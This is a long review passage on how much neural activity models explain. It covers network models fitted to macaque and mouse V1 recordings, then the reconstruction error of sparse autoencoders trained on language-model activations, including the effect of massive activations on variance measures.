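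The offset that Lin and colleagues described is harder to accommodate. If it raises the first detector's rate from 10 to 11 spikes per second and the second's from 5 to 11, comparing the two no longer shows which pattern is present. A later area could undo the change only if it had another source of information about the offset. V1 would then be passing on a mixture of image features and the animal's state, and the list of features would describe only part of that signal.

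The mixture might itself be useful for vision. Olshausen proposes that V1 infers the causes of an image. If so, signals from higher areas would carry the brain's current interpretation, which could differ from trial to trial when the picture is ambiguous. The resulting activity would not repeat, so averaging over trials would remove it along with the random spikes. A model could therefore reach the noise ceiling without accounting for this activity.

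## What neural networks fitted to V1 recordings explain

In 2005, David and Gallant's better model captured only about 40 percent of the explainable variance in macaque V1, even after a generous correction for limited data. Over the past decade, researchers have fitted artificial neural networks to much larger recordings. These networks predict V1 responses better than the older models did, but how much better depends on the species, the stimuli and which neurons researchers exclude from the score.

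### A shared network and a readout for each neuron

Most of these models have two parts. The core is a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which each layer slides a set of small filters over its input and passes the results through a threshold or a similar curve. The first layer filters the image, and each later layer filters the output of the layer before it. The core thus turns an image into a stack of maps, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each place. The readout predicts one neuron's firing from the features at the position of its receptive field. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, write the prediction for neuron $i$ in essentially this form:

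$$\hat r_i = z_i \cdot \Phi(x)_{p_i} .$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the core's output for image $x$, $p_i$ is the position of neuron $i$'s receptive field, and $z_i$ is the neuron's list of weights. Suppose the core computes three features, with values 2, 0 and 1 at a certain position. A neuron there with weights 3, 1 and −2 gets a prediction of 4, and another neuron there with weights 0, 1 and 5 gets a prediction of 5. All the neurons share the core, on the theory that many V1 neurons do much the same computation at different places. Each neuron's data therefore help to fit the features for the others.

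Some researchers fit the core and the readouts together to the recordings. Others take the core from a network already trained to name the objects in photographs, and fit only the readouts. Both groups test the model on images they did not use for fitting.

Most of the scores below are shares of explainable variance. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) compute these shares from single trials in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* by subtracting the noise variance from both the model's error and the total variance before comparing the two.

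### Macaque V1

Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, fitted a network with two convolutional layers to recordings that another group had made in three anaesthetized macaques. Each animal had seen 270 natural images, 20 times each. Across 355 neurons, the average correlation between the predicted and recorded rates was 0.56. Kindel and colleagues estimated that noise would limit a perfect model to a correlation of 0.85. For 54 neurons, or 15 percent, the network came within 10 percent of the limit set by noise.

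The network reached 66 percent of the maximum possible correlation, or about 43 percent of the explainable variance. Even when predictions for a neuron reach 90 percent of its maximum correlation, about a fifth of its explainable variance remains unexplained. Each score comes from only 54 test images, so some neurons may have scored near their maximum by luck.

Kindel and colleagues compared their network with a linear model whose average correlation was 0.008, and took the difference as a sign that the network's nonlinear processing mattered. This comparison is weak because the linear model had to fit 1,089 weights, one for each pixel of a 33 by 33 image, from about 216 training images. It could hardly have succeeded even for a perfectly linear neuron.

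Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, ran a fairer contest. They recorded from 262 neurons in two awake macaques and kept the 166 in which the stimulus accounted for at least 15 percent of the variance. The monkeys saw 1,450 photographs and four sets of artificial textures made from them, 7,250 images in all, each for 60 milliseconds. Cadena and colleagues then compared several models on the same neurons and the same test images:

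| Model | Numbers fitted to the V1 data | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear filter with an output curve | 1,601 per neuron | 16.3% |
| Bank of Gabor filters with energy terms | 5,545 per neuron | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network trained on the recordings | 23,936 shared and 867 per neuron | 49.8% |
| Network trained on object recognition | 512 shared and 25,601 per neuron | 51.6% |

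The Gabor bank models each neuron as a combination of many striped filters and energy units, a modern form of Hubel and Wiesel's account of V1. It scores nearly three times as high as the single linear filter, and the deep networks score only four to six points higher than the bank. Hubel and Wiesel's account therefore explains most of the variance that the deep networks explain, provided each neuron can combine many filters.

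Cadena and colleagues tried to predict V1 responses from each of the 16 convolutional layers of the object-recognition network, VGG-19. The first layer explained 31 percent, and the score peaked at the fifth layer, then fell steadily. They concluded that V1 is several nonlinear steps away from the image, rather than one or two. Shrinking or enlarging the images moved the best layer somewhat, because it changed the size of each unit's receptive field, but no combination of layer and image size beat the fifth layer at the original size.

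Du and colleagues have since overturned the conclusion about depth. They fitted their own networks to the same 166 neurons and explained 56 percent of the explainable variance with two convolutional layers, and four layers did no better. Their networks let each neuron add up features over a wider area of the image, which in mouse data accounted for most of their shallow networks' advantage over earlier designs. The extra layers in earlier models may have made up for a restricted readout.

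Even so, 44 percent of the explainable variance in these macaque neurons remains unexplained. Some of it may come from the outer parts of the images, which were two degrees wide and faded out towards the edge, because the models saw only the central 1.1 degrees. More data would probably also help. Cadena and colleagues found that the network trained directly on V1 needed the whole data set to reach its best score, while the readouts on the object-recognition network did equally well with a fifth of it. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* describes larger macaque recordings, with 302 neurons and 34,000 photographs for one monkey, and 299 neurons and 49,000 photographs for another.

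### Mouse V1

Most of the larger recordings come from mice. Experimenters can engineer mouse V1 neurons to glow when they fire, and a microscope then records thousands of cells at once, though it measures calcium inside the cells instead of spikes. For the 2022 Sensorium competition, experimenters showed mice about 5,000 photographs once each, and another 100 photographs ten times each to test the predictions. They recorded more than 7,000 neurons per mouse, as well as the mouse's running speed, pupil size and pupil position, because behaviour changes V1 responses.

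The competition let researchers compare designs on common data. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* (Deng, Schwendeman and Guan, 2024) describes the winning entry, which combined several models and used the positions of objects in the photographs. It improved on existing models by 15 to 30 percent in predictions across animals. *V1T* (Li, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2023) replaced the convolutional core with a transformer, a network that lets every part of the image influence every other part, and reported gains of 12.7 and 19.1 percent on two mouse data sets. These gains are relative, so an improvement of 12.7 percent would raise a model's correlation with the recordings from 0.4 to 0.45.

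Better data improved the networks' predictions more than better designs did. Du and colleagues recorded 29,608 neurons in six mice, showed each mouse roughly 30,000 to 50,000 images, and shifted the images as the eye moved. Their network explained 73 percent of the explainable variance in the neurons that responded reliably. The standard design from the Sensorium competition explained 68 percent in their data, up from 44 percent in an earlier data set. The richer recordings therefore seem to have added about 24 points and the new design another 5, although the two data sets come from different animals.

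In the same mouse neurons, a linear filter with an output curve explained 31 percent. Du and colleagues also modeled each neuron with the best match from 6,720 Gabor filters, combining a simple and a complex response, which explained only 21 percent. The textbook description of a V1 neuron as a single striped filter, simple or complex, therefore misses most of how mouse neurons respond to photographs, even though their linear receptive fields look like Gabor filters.

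The gap between 73 percent in the mouse and 56 percent in the macaque may not reflect a difference between the species. The macaque data set has fewer than 6,000 training images, and Du and colleagues found that their mouse models improved substantially with more images. The recording method, how long each image was shown and the choice of neurons also differ between the two data sets.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained the core of a neural network on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The core has a memory for earlier frames, and other parts of the model correct for the mouse's gaze, running speed and pupil size. They then froze the core and fitted only the other parts to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of video per mouse, the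 new models reached a median normalized correlation of 0.65, whereas models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of video to do as well.

Normalized correlation is the correlation divided by its noise ceiling. Its square is an upper limit on the share of explainable variance, because errors in the size of the predicted responses don't affect a correlation. A value of 0.65 corresponds to at most 42 percent. For a separate set of recordings, with about 42 minutes of video each, the frozen core raised the median normalized correlation from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. The higher range corresponds to at most 34 to 58 percent of the explainable variance. The recordings include several visual areas, but Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between V1 and the others. Responses to films still seem harder to predict than responses to photographs, though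 the experiments differ so much that the comparison is uncertain.

The networks also provide evidence in the dispute over whether to build V1 models from simple or natural stimuli. Wang and colleagues trained on natural videos alone and predicted responses to drifting striped patches, flashing dots, filtered noise and fields of moving dots. The frozen core helped with all of them, so a model built from natural scenes can carry over to laboratory stimuli. In the macaque, Cadena and colleagues found that networks trained only on the simplest textures, which look more like noise than photographs, predicted responses to photographs about as well as networks trained on photographs. That result supports Rust and Movshon's view that natural images are unnecessary for building a model, but the textures were made from photographs and were much more varied than gratings.

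### The neurons that the scores leave out

Researchers calculate a model's share of explainable variance only on the neurons they keep. Cadena and colleagues dropped 96 of their 262 neurons, and Du and colleagues dropped 15,104 of 29,608, because the stimulus accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance in those neurons' responses. This rule excludes neurons whose scores would be meaningless, but most of the variance in neurons just above the threshold still can't be predicted from the stimulus. If a model explains 73 percent of the explainable variance in a neuron at the threshold, it predicts only 11 percent of the neuron's total variance.

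Replacing David and Gallant's 40 percent with 56 percent in Olshausen and Field's product lowers the unexplained part of V1 from 84 to 78 percent. The best networks available for the macaque have moved the estimate by only six points because most of the unexplained part comes from neurons that nobody has recorded. If the neurons that Cadena and colleagues dropped were counted as wholly unexplained, the total would rise to 86 percent. That figure is too high, because an image model has little to predict in a neuron whose response hardly varies with the image, and Olshausen's 60 percent of missing neurons already includes some that do not respond to the stimuli.

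Electrodes are biased towards cells that fire often. Imaging partly avoids this bias because it records every cell that glows in the field of view, though it misses cells that stay silent throughout the session. The reliability rule may bring the bias back. If a neuron fires for only one natural image in ten thousand, it will probably not respond to any of the 500 test images that Du and colleagues repeated, so it will look unreliable however precisely it responds. Sparse coding predicts that many V1 neurons are selective in roughly this way.

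In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues analysed imaging data from 2,121 neurons in two awake macaques that had seen up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns, such as bars, curves and corners. They kept the 1,413 neurons that responded clearly to at least 50 patterns. They report that most of the discarded neurons responded weakly to every pattern, rather than being sharply tuned to a few. But these patterns are a narrow sample of what V1 encounters, so a neuron that hardly responded to any of them may still respond strongly to some natural image.

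### Most exciting images

A fitted network lets a researcher search for the image that would drive a neuron hardest. Starting from random noise, the researcher calculates how slightly brightening each pixel would change the neuron's predicted firing rate, adjusts all the pixels to raise that rate, and repeats this many times under a limit on contrast. For a neuron with one linear filter, the search ends at an image of that filter, so the result generalizes the receptive field map to neurons whose responses no single filter describes.

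Kindel and colleagues used their fitted network to generate images for some of their best-predicted macaque neurons, aiming for firing rates from low to high within each neuron's normal range. The images for one cell showed a bright and dark centre-surround pattern, and those for another showed a striped patch, both familiar from textbooks. The images for two others showed textures spread over the image without a definite location. Kindel and colleagues described these two cells as new types of V1 neuron, but they had worked from another group's recordings and could not show the images to the animals, so the textures are untested predictions of the model.

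In 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues tested a network's predictions in mouse V1 with a method they called inception loops. They recorded neurons' responses to natural images, fitted a network to those responses, and used it to synthesize the image predicted to excite each neuron most. They then showed these images to the mice while recording from the same neurons. The images often differed from the oriented edges and stripes that physiologists had long considered the best stimuli for V1 cells.

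A neuron's most exciting image, like the label "edge detector", describes only the peak of its response. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* therefore uses inception loops to study invariance, the range of images that excite a neuron equally well. It combines a network fitted to the neurons with a map of their connections, and reports that V1 neurons tend to be more invariant than the neurons that send them signals. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's conjecture that complex cells collect input from simple cells.

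Du and colleagues found a similar pattern inside their models. They showed mice crops from 16 photographs of textures and measured how consistently each neuron distinguished one texture from another across crops. In the models, this consistency hardly grew in the two convolutional layers but rose sharply in the readout, which adds up features across positions. Neurons whose models added over a wider area were more consistent. The models matched the recorded neurons' consistency well, but this does not prove that the cortex achieves it in the same step.

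### Functional types and sparse coding features

If V1 neurons were detectors of a few standard kinds, the readout weights of a fitted network should fall into groups, because neurons of the same kind would use the same features in the same proportions. Earlier attempts to group mouse V1 neurons this way had found no clear boundaries. To test whether the models had missed them, Nellen and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favors tight clusters of readout weights.

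They checked the method on marmoset retinal ganglion cells, whose types physiologists already know. Three training runs from different random starting points grouped the cells almost identically, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. The model still predicted the cells' responses well.

In mouse V1, the new term roughly doubled the agreement between runs, but no number of groups between 5 and 60 stood out. When Nellen and colleagues strengthened the term until the clusters looked distinct, the network's predictions became worse, so the clusters had come from erasing real differences between neurons. They concluded that excitatory neurons in mouse V1 form a continuum. Olshausen had raised a similar doubt about simple and complex cells. But the recordings were of mouse neurons responding to still images, so the result does not settle whether simple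 and complex cells are separate classes in cats and monkeys.

Wu and colleagues tested whether V1 neurons use the kinds of features that sparse coding predicts. Small sparse dictionaries trained on photographs contain mostly striped patches, but larger ones also contain corners, curves and crosses. They took 24 such elements from a dictionary trained on natural images and fixed them as the first layer of a network, so that only the later stages were fitted to the recordings. A second network used fixed Gabor filters instead, and a third learned its own filters.

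For the first monkey, the average correlation with the recorded responses was 0.453 with sparse coding elements and 0.377 with Gabor filters. Adding centre-surround filters to the Gabor set raised its average only to 0.395. The advantage of the sparse coding elements was largest for the approximately 40 percent of neurons that responded to complex patterns but not to plain bars or edges. For these neurons, the average was 0.408 with sparse coding elements and 0.319 with Gabor filters, compared with 0.424 and 0.389 for neurons tuned to simple orientations. The second monkey showed the same pattern.

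The network that learned its own filters scored 0.448, almost the same as the network with sparse coding elements, although it fitted about twice as many parameters. Features learned from photographs alone therefore describe macaque V1 about as well as features learned from the neurons, and better than the classical filters. This is the best evidence so far that sparse dictionaries resemble V1 in more than the shapes of simple-cell receptive fields, but it supports only part of the theory. Wu and colleagues applied each element as an ordinary filter, which leaves out the competition between units. They also used artificial patterns chosen to reveal complex selectivity. Cadena and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had yet turned sparse coding into a model that predicts V1 responses to natural images.

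### Prediction and understanding

Many scientists doubt that a better score means a better understanding of V1. They object that a network with millions of weights replaces one opaque system with another. Cadena and colleagues concede that their best models "lack a concise intuitive description". In *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, a meeting abstract on a later visual area, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) point out that it is hard to identify the few filters that matter for each neuron in a model with hundreds of them.

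The networks are hard to understand because each feature depends on many others, which is not true of a linear filter. The number of weights is not the main difficulty, at least for networks trained on V1 itself. The three-layer network that Cadena and colleagues fitted to 166 neurons has about 168,000 parameters, fewer than the 266,000 or so in their linear model, which needs a separate filter for each neuron. Only the readouts on the object-recognition network have millions of parameters, 4.25 million in all, and Cadena and colleagues had to push most of them towards zero. Without that restriction, the share of explainable variance that the model explained fell from 52 to 33 percent.

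A second complaint is that good prediction does not single out one explanation. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, used 32 different vision networks to predict responses in four visual areas of the cortex, including V1, and found that many of them score about equally well. They split the prediction error into parts, one for each independent pattern of variation in the network's features, and described how the parts are distributed. If $W_i$ is the error left in pattern $i$, then

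$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i W_i^2}, \qquad D = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}, \qquad \text{total error} = R\sqrt{D} .$$

A network with all its error, 0.3, in one pattern has $R = 0.3$ and $D = 1$. A network with an error of 0.03 in each of ten patterns has $R \approx 0.095$ and $D = 10$. Both have a total error of 0.3, but the first fails on one kind of variation in the neurons' responses, while the second is slightly wrong on ten. Canatar and colleagues found that networks with similar scores differed widely in how their error was spread across patterns.

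Canatar and colleagues also found that in V1, unlike in later areas, trained networks predicted responses only slightly better than networks with random weights. This weakens Cadena and colleagues' suggestion that the missing intuitive description of V1 could be replaced by a simple principle, that features like those of V1 emerge when a network is trained to recognize objects. A layered arrangement of filters and thresholds may account for much of the fit, whatever the network's purpose. However, networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their input did match early visual cortex better.

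Defenders of the networks reply that researchers can run unlimited experiments on a model but not on a living neuron. Wang and colleagues built models of neurons from about 42 minutes of recording per session. Researchers then mapped the wiring of those neurons in slices of the same brain, which destroys the tissue, but the models can still be run on any new stimulus. Such experiments are only as reliable as the model, however, and synthesized images are the stimuli most likely to lie outside the range on which it was tested. Inception loops address this by showing the images to the animal and recording the neurons' responses. Without that check, a researcher studying a model of macaque V1 relies on a system that leaves 44 percent of the explainable variance unexplained.

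Defenders also reply that researchers can make the models smaller. Du and colleagues reduced the first layer of their networks to 16 filters, most of which look like striped patches or centre-surround spots. The second layer needed about 320 features for the whole population, but far fewer for any one neuron. They therefore gave each neuron its own small network, a minimodel, with the 16 shared filters and a penalty that removed unnecessary second-layer features. On average, 32 features remained for each mouse neuron and only 7 for each macaque neuron. The macaque minimodels explained 56 percent of the explainable variance, as much as the full network did. The mouse minimodels explained 71 percent, compared with 73 percent for the full network. Fitting thousands of neurons together brought almost no benefit, although researchers had designed shared cores for that purpose.

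Benjamin Cowley and colleagues had also compressed large network models of neurons in macaque V4 into small ones. Compression also seems to work for models of human brain scans, in which each measurement pools the activity of many neurons. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* reports that compressed networks predict some parts of the visual cortex better than uncompressed ones. These results count against Chirimuuta's argument that scientists must give up accuracy to gain intelligibility, at least over the range researchers have tried. A macaque minimodel is about as accurate as any published model of the same cells, and a researcher can inspect all its filters on one page.

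Minimodels make each neuron easier to describe, but they do not yet give a short description of V1. Du and colleagues found no groups among the second-layer features of different mice, and each neuron seems to combine the 16 filters in its own way. They describe V1 as a large expansion of a small filter bank. This agrees with the physiologists who defended the linear filter as the right first stage, but it also suggests that a few mechanisms common to every cell would not explain the remaining variance. Cadena and colleagues had expected a more uniform mechanism, possibly normalization or sparse coding, because their networks improved on the Gabor bank equally for simple and complex cells and for sharply and broadly tuned ones. Both findings could be right if a common mechanism such as division acts on inputs that differ from neuron to neuron.

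Du and colleagues drew testable predictions from their small models. If the first layer corresponds to a stage of the visual system, its responses may resemble those of LGN cells. If a V1 neuron's tolerance for different samples of a texture arises only when the neuron adds up its inputs, the inputs themselves should show very little tolerance. New sensors that light up at synapses may let experimenters observe many of a single cell's inputs at once.

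## What sparse dictionaries leave out of network activations

Published estimates of the share of activation variance that SAEs fail to reconstruct range from less than 0.1 percent to about 35 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers measure it. For SAEs with about 60 active latents per token, a realistic estimate is between a tenth and a third. None of this unexplained variance is trial-to-trial noise, unlike part of the unexplained variance in V1.

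### Variance and prediction loss

Researchers measure the gap between the true activation and the one rebuilt from the dictionary in two main ways. One is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The other is to replace the true activation with the rebuilt one, run the remaining layers, and record how much worse the network predicts the next token.

The prediction loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the network gives that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If the substitution lowers the probability to 0.4, the loss rises by 0.22 to 0.92. An average rise of 0.1 over many tokens means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 10 percent.

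A rise in loss means little without something to compare it with. Early studies of SAEs compared it with the damage done by setting the whole activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}} .$$

If the network's normal loss is 2.5, its loss with the activation set to zero is 12.5, and its loss with the reconstruction is 2.68, the SAE recovers 98.2 percent of the loss added by zeroing. Zeroing the activation raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

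In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. They distrusted this score, so they also estimated how much training compute a language model would need to match GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction in place, which was about 10 percent of what GPT-4 had used. The two figures differ so much because loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute.

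The FVU and the loss are related, but neither determines the other. When Gao and colleagues changed only the size of the dictionary, the rise in loss followed a power law in the reconstruction error. The power law did not hold when they changed the number of active latents in a trained SAE. The loss also depends on the direction of the error. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that SAE errors raise the loss more than random vectors of the same length. In follow-up studies, that excess disappeared when the comparison vector pointed from one real activation towards another. This suggests that networks are more sensitive to changes in the directions in which their activations normally vary, and that SAE errors lie largely in those directions.

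### What a larger dictionary recovers

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's production models. Each SAE had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and left at most 35 percent of the variance unexplained.

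In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 percent of the latents in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. As a result, the largest dictionary had only about four times as many active latents as the middle one (roughly 12 million compared with 2.7 million), although it was eight times the size.

Training loss fell as a power law in training compute. This loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, so it does not show how quickly the error alone falls. The penalty also shrinks the active latents, which may account for some of the missing variance. To estimate how much shrinkage contributes, Gao and colleagues readjusted the sizes of the active latents in SAEs trained with such a penalty. This improved reconstruction but closed only part of the gap with TopK SAEs, which need no penalty.

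Under a power law, each doubling of the dictionary's size cuts the error by the same proportion. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents between 0.12 and 0.18 for SAEs trained on vectors that represent research abstracts. At these exponents, doubling the number of latents removes 8 to 12 percent of the error, and halving the error takes about 50 to 320 times as many latents.

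For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that a power law fitted much better with a constant added:

$$\text{FVU}(n) = A\,n^{-b} + c ,$$

where $n$ is the number of latents and $A$, $b$ and $c$ depend on how many may be active at once. For 128 active latents, their fitted coefficients give $A \approx 2.14$, $b \approx 0.22$ and $c \approx 0.177$. The table shows what the formula predicts, as percentages of variance. The last row goes well beyond the largest SAE they trained.

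| Latents | Part that falls with size | Constant | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 thousand | 15.9 | 17.7 | 33.6 |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 |
| 17 million | 5.4 | 17.7 | 23.1 |
| 268 million | 2.9 | 17.7 | 20.6 |

At 17 million latents, about three quarters of the remaining error would persist however large the dictionary became. Using more active latents reduces this part only a little, from 19.9 percent with 32 active latents to 17.7 percent with 128. The formula holds only while the active latents are few compared with the coordinates of the activation.

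Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant. They suggested that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary would learn so slowly that its error on the noise would hardly fall as the dictionary grew. But the constant is an extrapolation, because nobody has trained a dictionary large enough to reach it. Over a limited range of sizes, a component of the error that shrinks very slowly looks the same as one that never shrinks. The constant was also estimated for one SAE design and one training method, and a better method might lower it.

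Engels and colleagues later fitted the same kind of curve, a power law with a constant, to public SAEs of Google's Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents. They also found that large SAEs have high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by one fixed number predicts a larger SAE's error well, so extra latents seem to reduce the error by roughly the same proportion on each token.

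Gao and colleagues also found that, with the number of active latents fixed, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are now several generations old, so on this trend dictionaries of the same size would probably leave more of a current model's activations unexplained.

Researchers want a dictionary to have meaningful latents as well as low error, but the FVU measures only the error. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, even though it would only be a list of activations.

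### The origin of the name

Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah introduced the term *dark matter* in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes that Anthropic published in July 2024. He used it for features that SAEs had not found, rather than for reconstruction error. His team's largest SAE had found about 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which implied at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, each correspondingly rarer in the training text.

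He suspected that most of a network's features might be of this kind and that researchers might never be able to resolve features below some level of rarity. He borrowed the term from astronomy, where it originally meant matter that nobody can observe directly but whose influence is observable. Templeton and colleagues' results on Claude 3 Sonnet support part of his argument. They found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it.

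Engels and colleagues then used the term for unexplained variance, which depends on how often the missing features are active as well as how many there are. Suppose that 1.3 billion features are missing, a hundred times Olah's 13 million, and that each accounts for a tenth of the variance on the tokens where it is active. If each is active on one token in a billion, an average of 1.3 are active per token, and together they account for 13 percent of the variance. If each is active on one token in 100 billion, they account for only 0.13 percent. We therefore can't infer the number of missing features from the FVU alone.

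Rare features are also a poor explanation for the constant in the scaling law. Larger dictionaries capture rarer features, so the error from missing them should fall as dictionaries grow. The constant would then come from something else, unless the features are so rare that no dictionary in the fitted range had begun to capture them.

### One direction with most of the variance

The lowest published FVUs are misleading for a different reason. Many language models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. These values depend little on what the text says, and seem to mark tokens to which later layers can direct attention when no other token is more relevant.

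Because variance grows with the square of the values, a few tokens with very large activations can dominate the total variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) measured this in ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lay along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

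Any error vector splits into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Let $w_1$ be the dominant direction's share of the total variance, and call the variance in all other directions the content variance, as Delisle and Tan do. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{1} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

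$\text{FVU}_1$ is the unexplained fraction along the dominant direction. SAEs rebuild that direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1} .$$

Suppose activations have a total variance of 1,000, with 990 along one direction and 10 across all the others. An SAE that reconstructs the dominant direction exactly and leaves an error of 3 in the others has a total FVU of 0.3 percent. The correction divides 0.003 by 0.01, the share of variance outside the dominant direction, and gives 30 percent, which matches the actual 3 out of 10. If the SAE also had an error of 0.1 along the dominant direction, the correction would give 31 percent. It can therefore overstate the error in the other directions but never understate it.

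Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active latents and found the correction accurate to within 0.2 percent of the measured value on nine models. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction has 99.888 percent of the variance. The SAEs explain 99.96 percent of the total variance, leaving 0.037 percent unexplained (the FVU). Dividing this by 0.00112, the share of variance outside the dominant direction, gives an FVU of 33 percent for the rest. The table gives some of their results, along with the rise in loss from one SAE per model.

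| Model | Variance along dominant direction | Total FVU | Content FVU | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Qwen dictionary's total FVU is 180 times lower than the Gemma dictionary's, yet substituting its reconstruction does more damage to the network's predictions. Content FVU ranks these two dictionaries correctly, but it does not predict the damage across all the models. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU in the table and the second largest rise in loss.

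These dictionaries are small, with four latents for each coordinate of the activation, and larger ones would leave less unexplained. In one set of runs on GPT-2, doubling the number of latents lowered the median content FVU from 14.9 to 13.1 percent, and doubling the number of active latents lowered it to 11.3 percent. SAEs also do far better than simpler methods. Reconstructing GPT-2's content variance from the 64 largest principal components after the first leaves 54 percent of it unexplained.

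The dominant direction itself causes part of the content error. On a token with massive activations, about 63 of an SAE's 64 active latents in Qwen-2.5-7B point partly along that direction, which leaves almost no capacity for anything else. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, Qwen's content FVU fell from 33 to 22 percent and the rise in loss shrank by 44 percent. In the other eight models, the content FVU fell by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent of its value, so most of the gap remains.

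The dominant direction also distorts judgments about which latents matter. Researchers often rank latents by how much the loss rises when they set each one to zero. An SAE might rebuild a signal of length 1 along the dominant direction from two latents, each 60 degrees away from it on opposite sides. Each contributes 0.5 along the direction and 0.87 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. Removing either latent leaves an error with a squared length of 1, the same as removing both. Each latent therefore looks as important as the whole signal, but a different pair at a different angle would have rebuilt it equally well. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

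Total variance is also a reasonable denominator. The network uses the dominant direction, so an SAE that failed to reconstruct it would seriously disrupt the network, and total FVU correctly includes this error. Instead of removing exactly one direction, researchers can rescale the activations before training so that all the main directions have similar variance. When Delisle and Tan did this on Qwen-2.5-7B, the content error fell by 39 percent but the total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value. Which SAE is better depends on which variance the researcher wants to explain.

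### Dictionaries released in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers do not train their own SAEs but download public ones, which Google and others release for many layers of a model at once. Delisle and Tan tested several of these collections and compared the content FVU with the total:

| Collection | Median ratio of content to total FVU |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |
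| SAEs for Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google, 2025) | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope (2026), all tokens | 98.8 |

At a ratio of 2.1, a total FVU of 10 percent would correspond to 21 percent outside the dominant direction. For the Qwen-Scope SAEs, a total FVU of 0.2 percent would correspond to about 20 percent outside it. The newest collections therefore need the correction more than the older ones. Without it, anyone comparing published scores may mistake an effect of the language model's activations for an improvement in the dictionary.

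Much of the difference comes from how the developers prepared the activations. OpenAI scaled each activation to the same length before training its GPT-2 SAEs, so massive activations could not dominate. For one of these SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 on the scaled activations but 10.9 on GPT-2's original activations. The developers of Qwen-Scope discarded activations of extreme length during training. When Delisle and Tan did the same in testing, they lost only about 0.8 percent of the tokens, and the ratios fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. The large ratios thus come from a few tokens of the kind excluded from training.

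Leaving out the first token of each text is a simpler remedy, but it does not always work. It cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7 percent. The problem also occurs in DINOv2, a vision network that learns from unlabelled pictures, where SAEs have a total FVU of 1.3 percent and a content FVU of 34 percent.

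### Error nodes in explanations of behaviour

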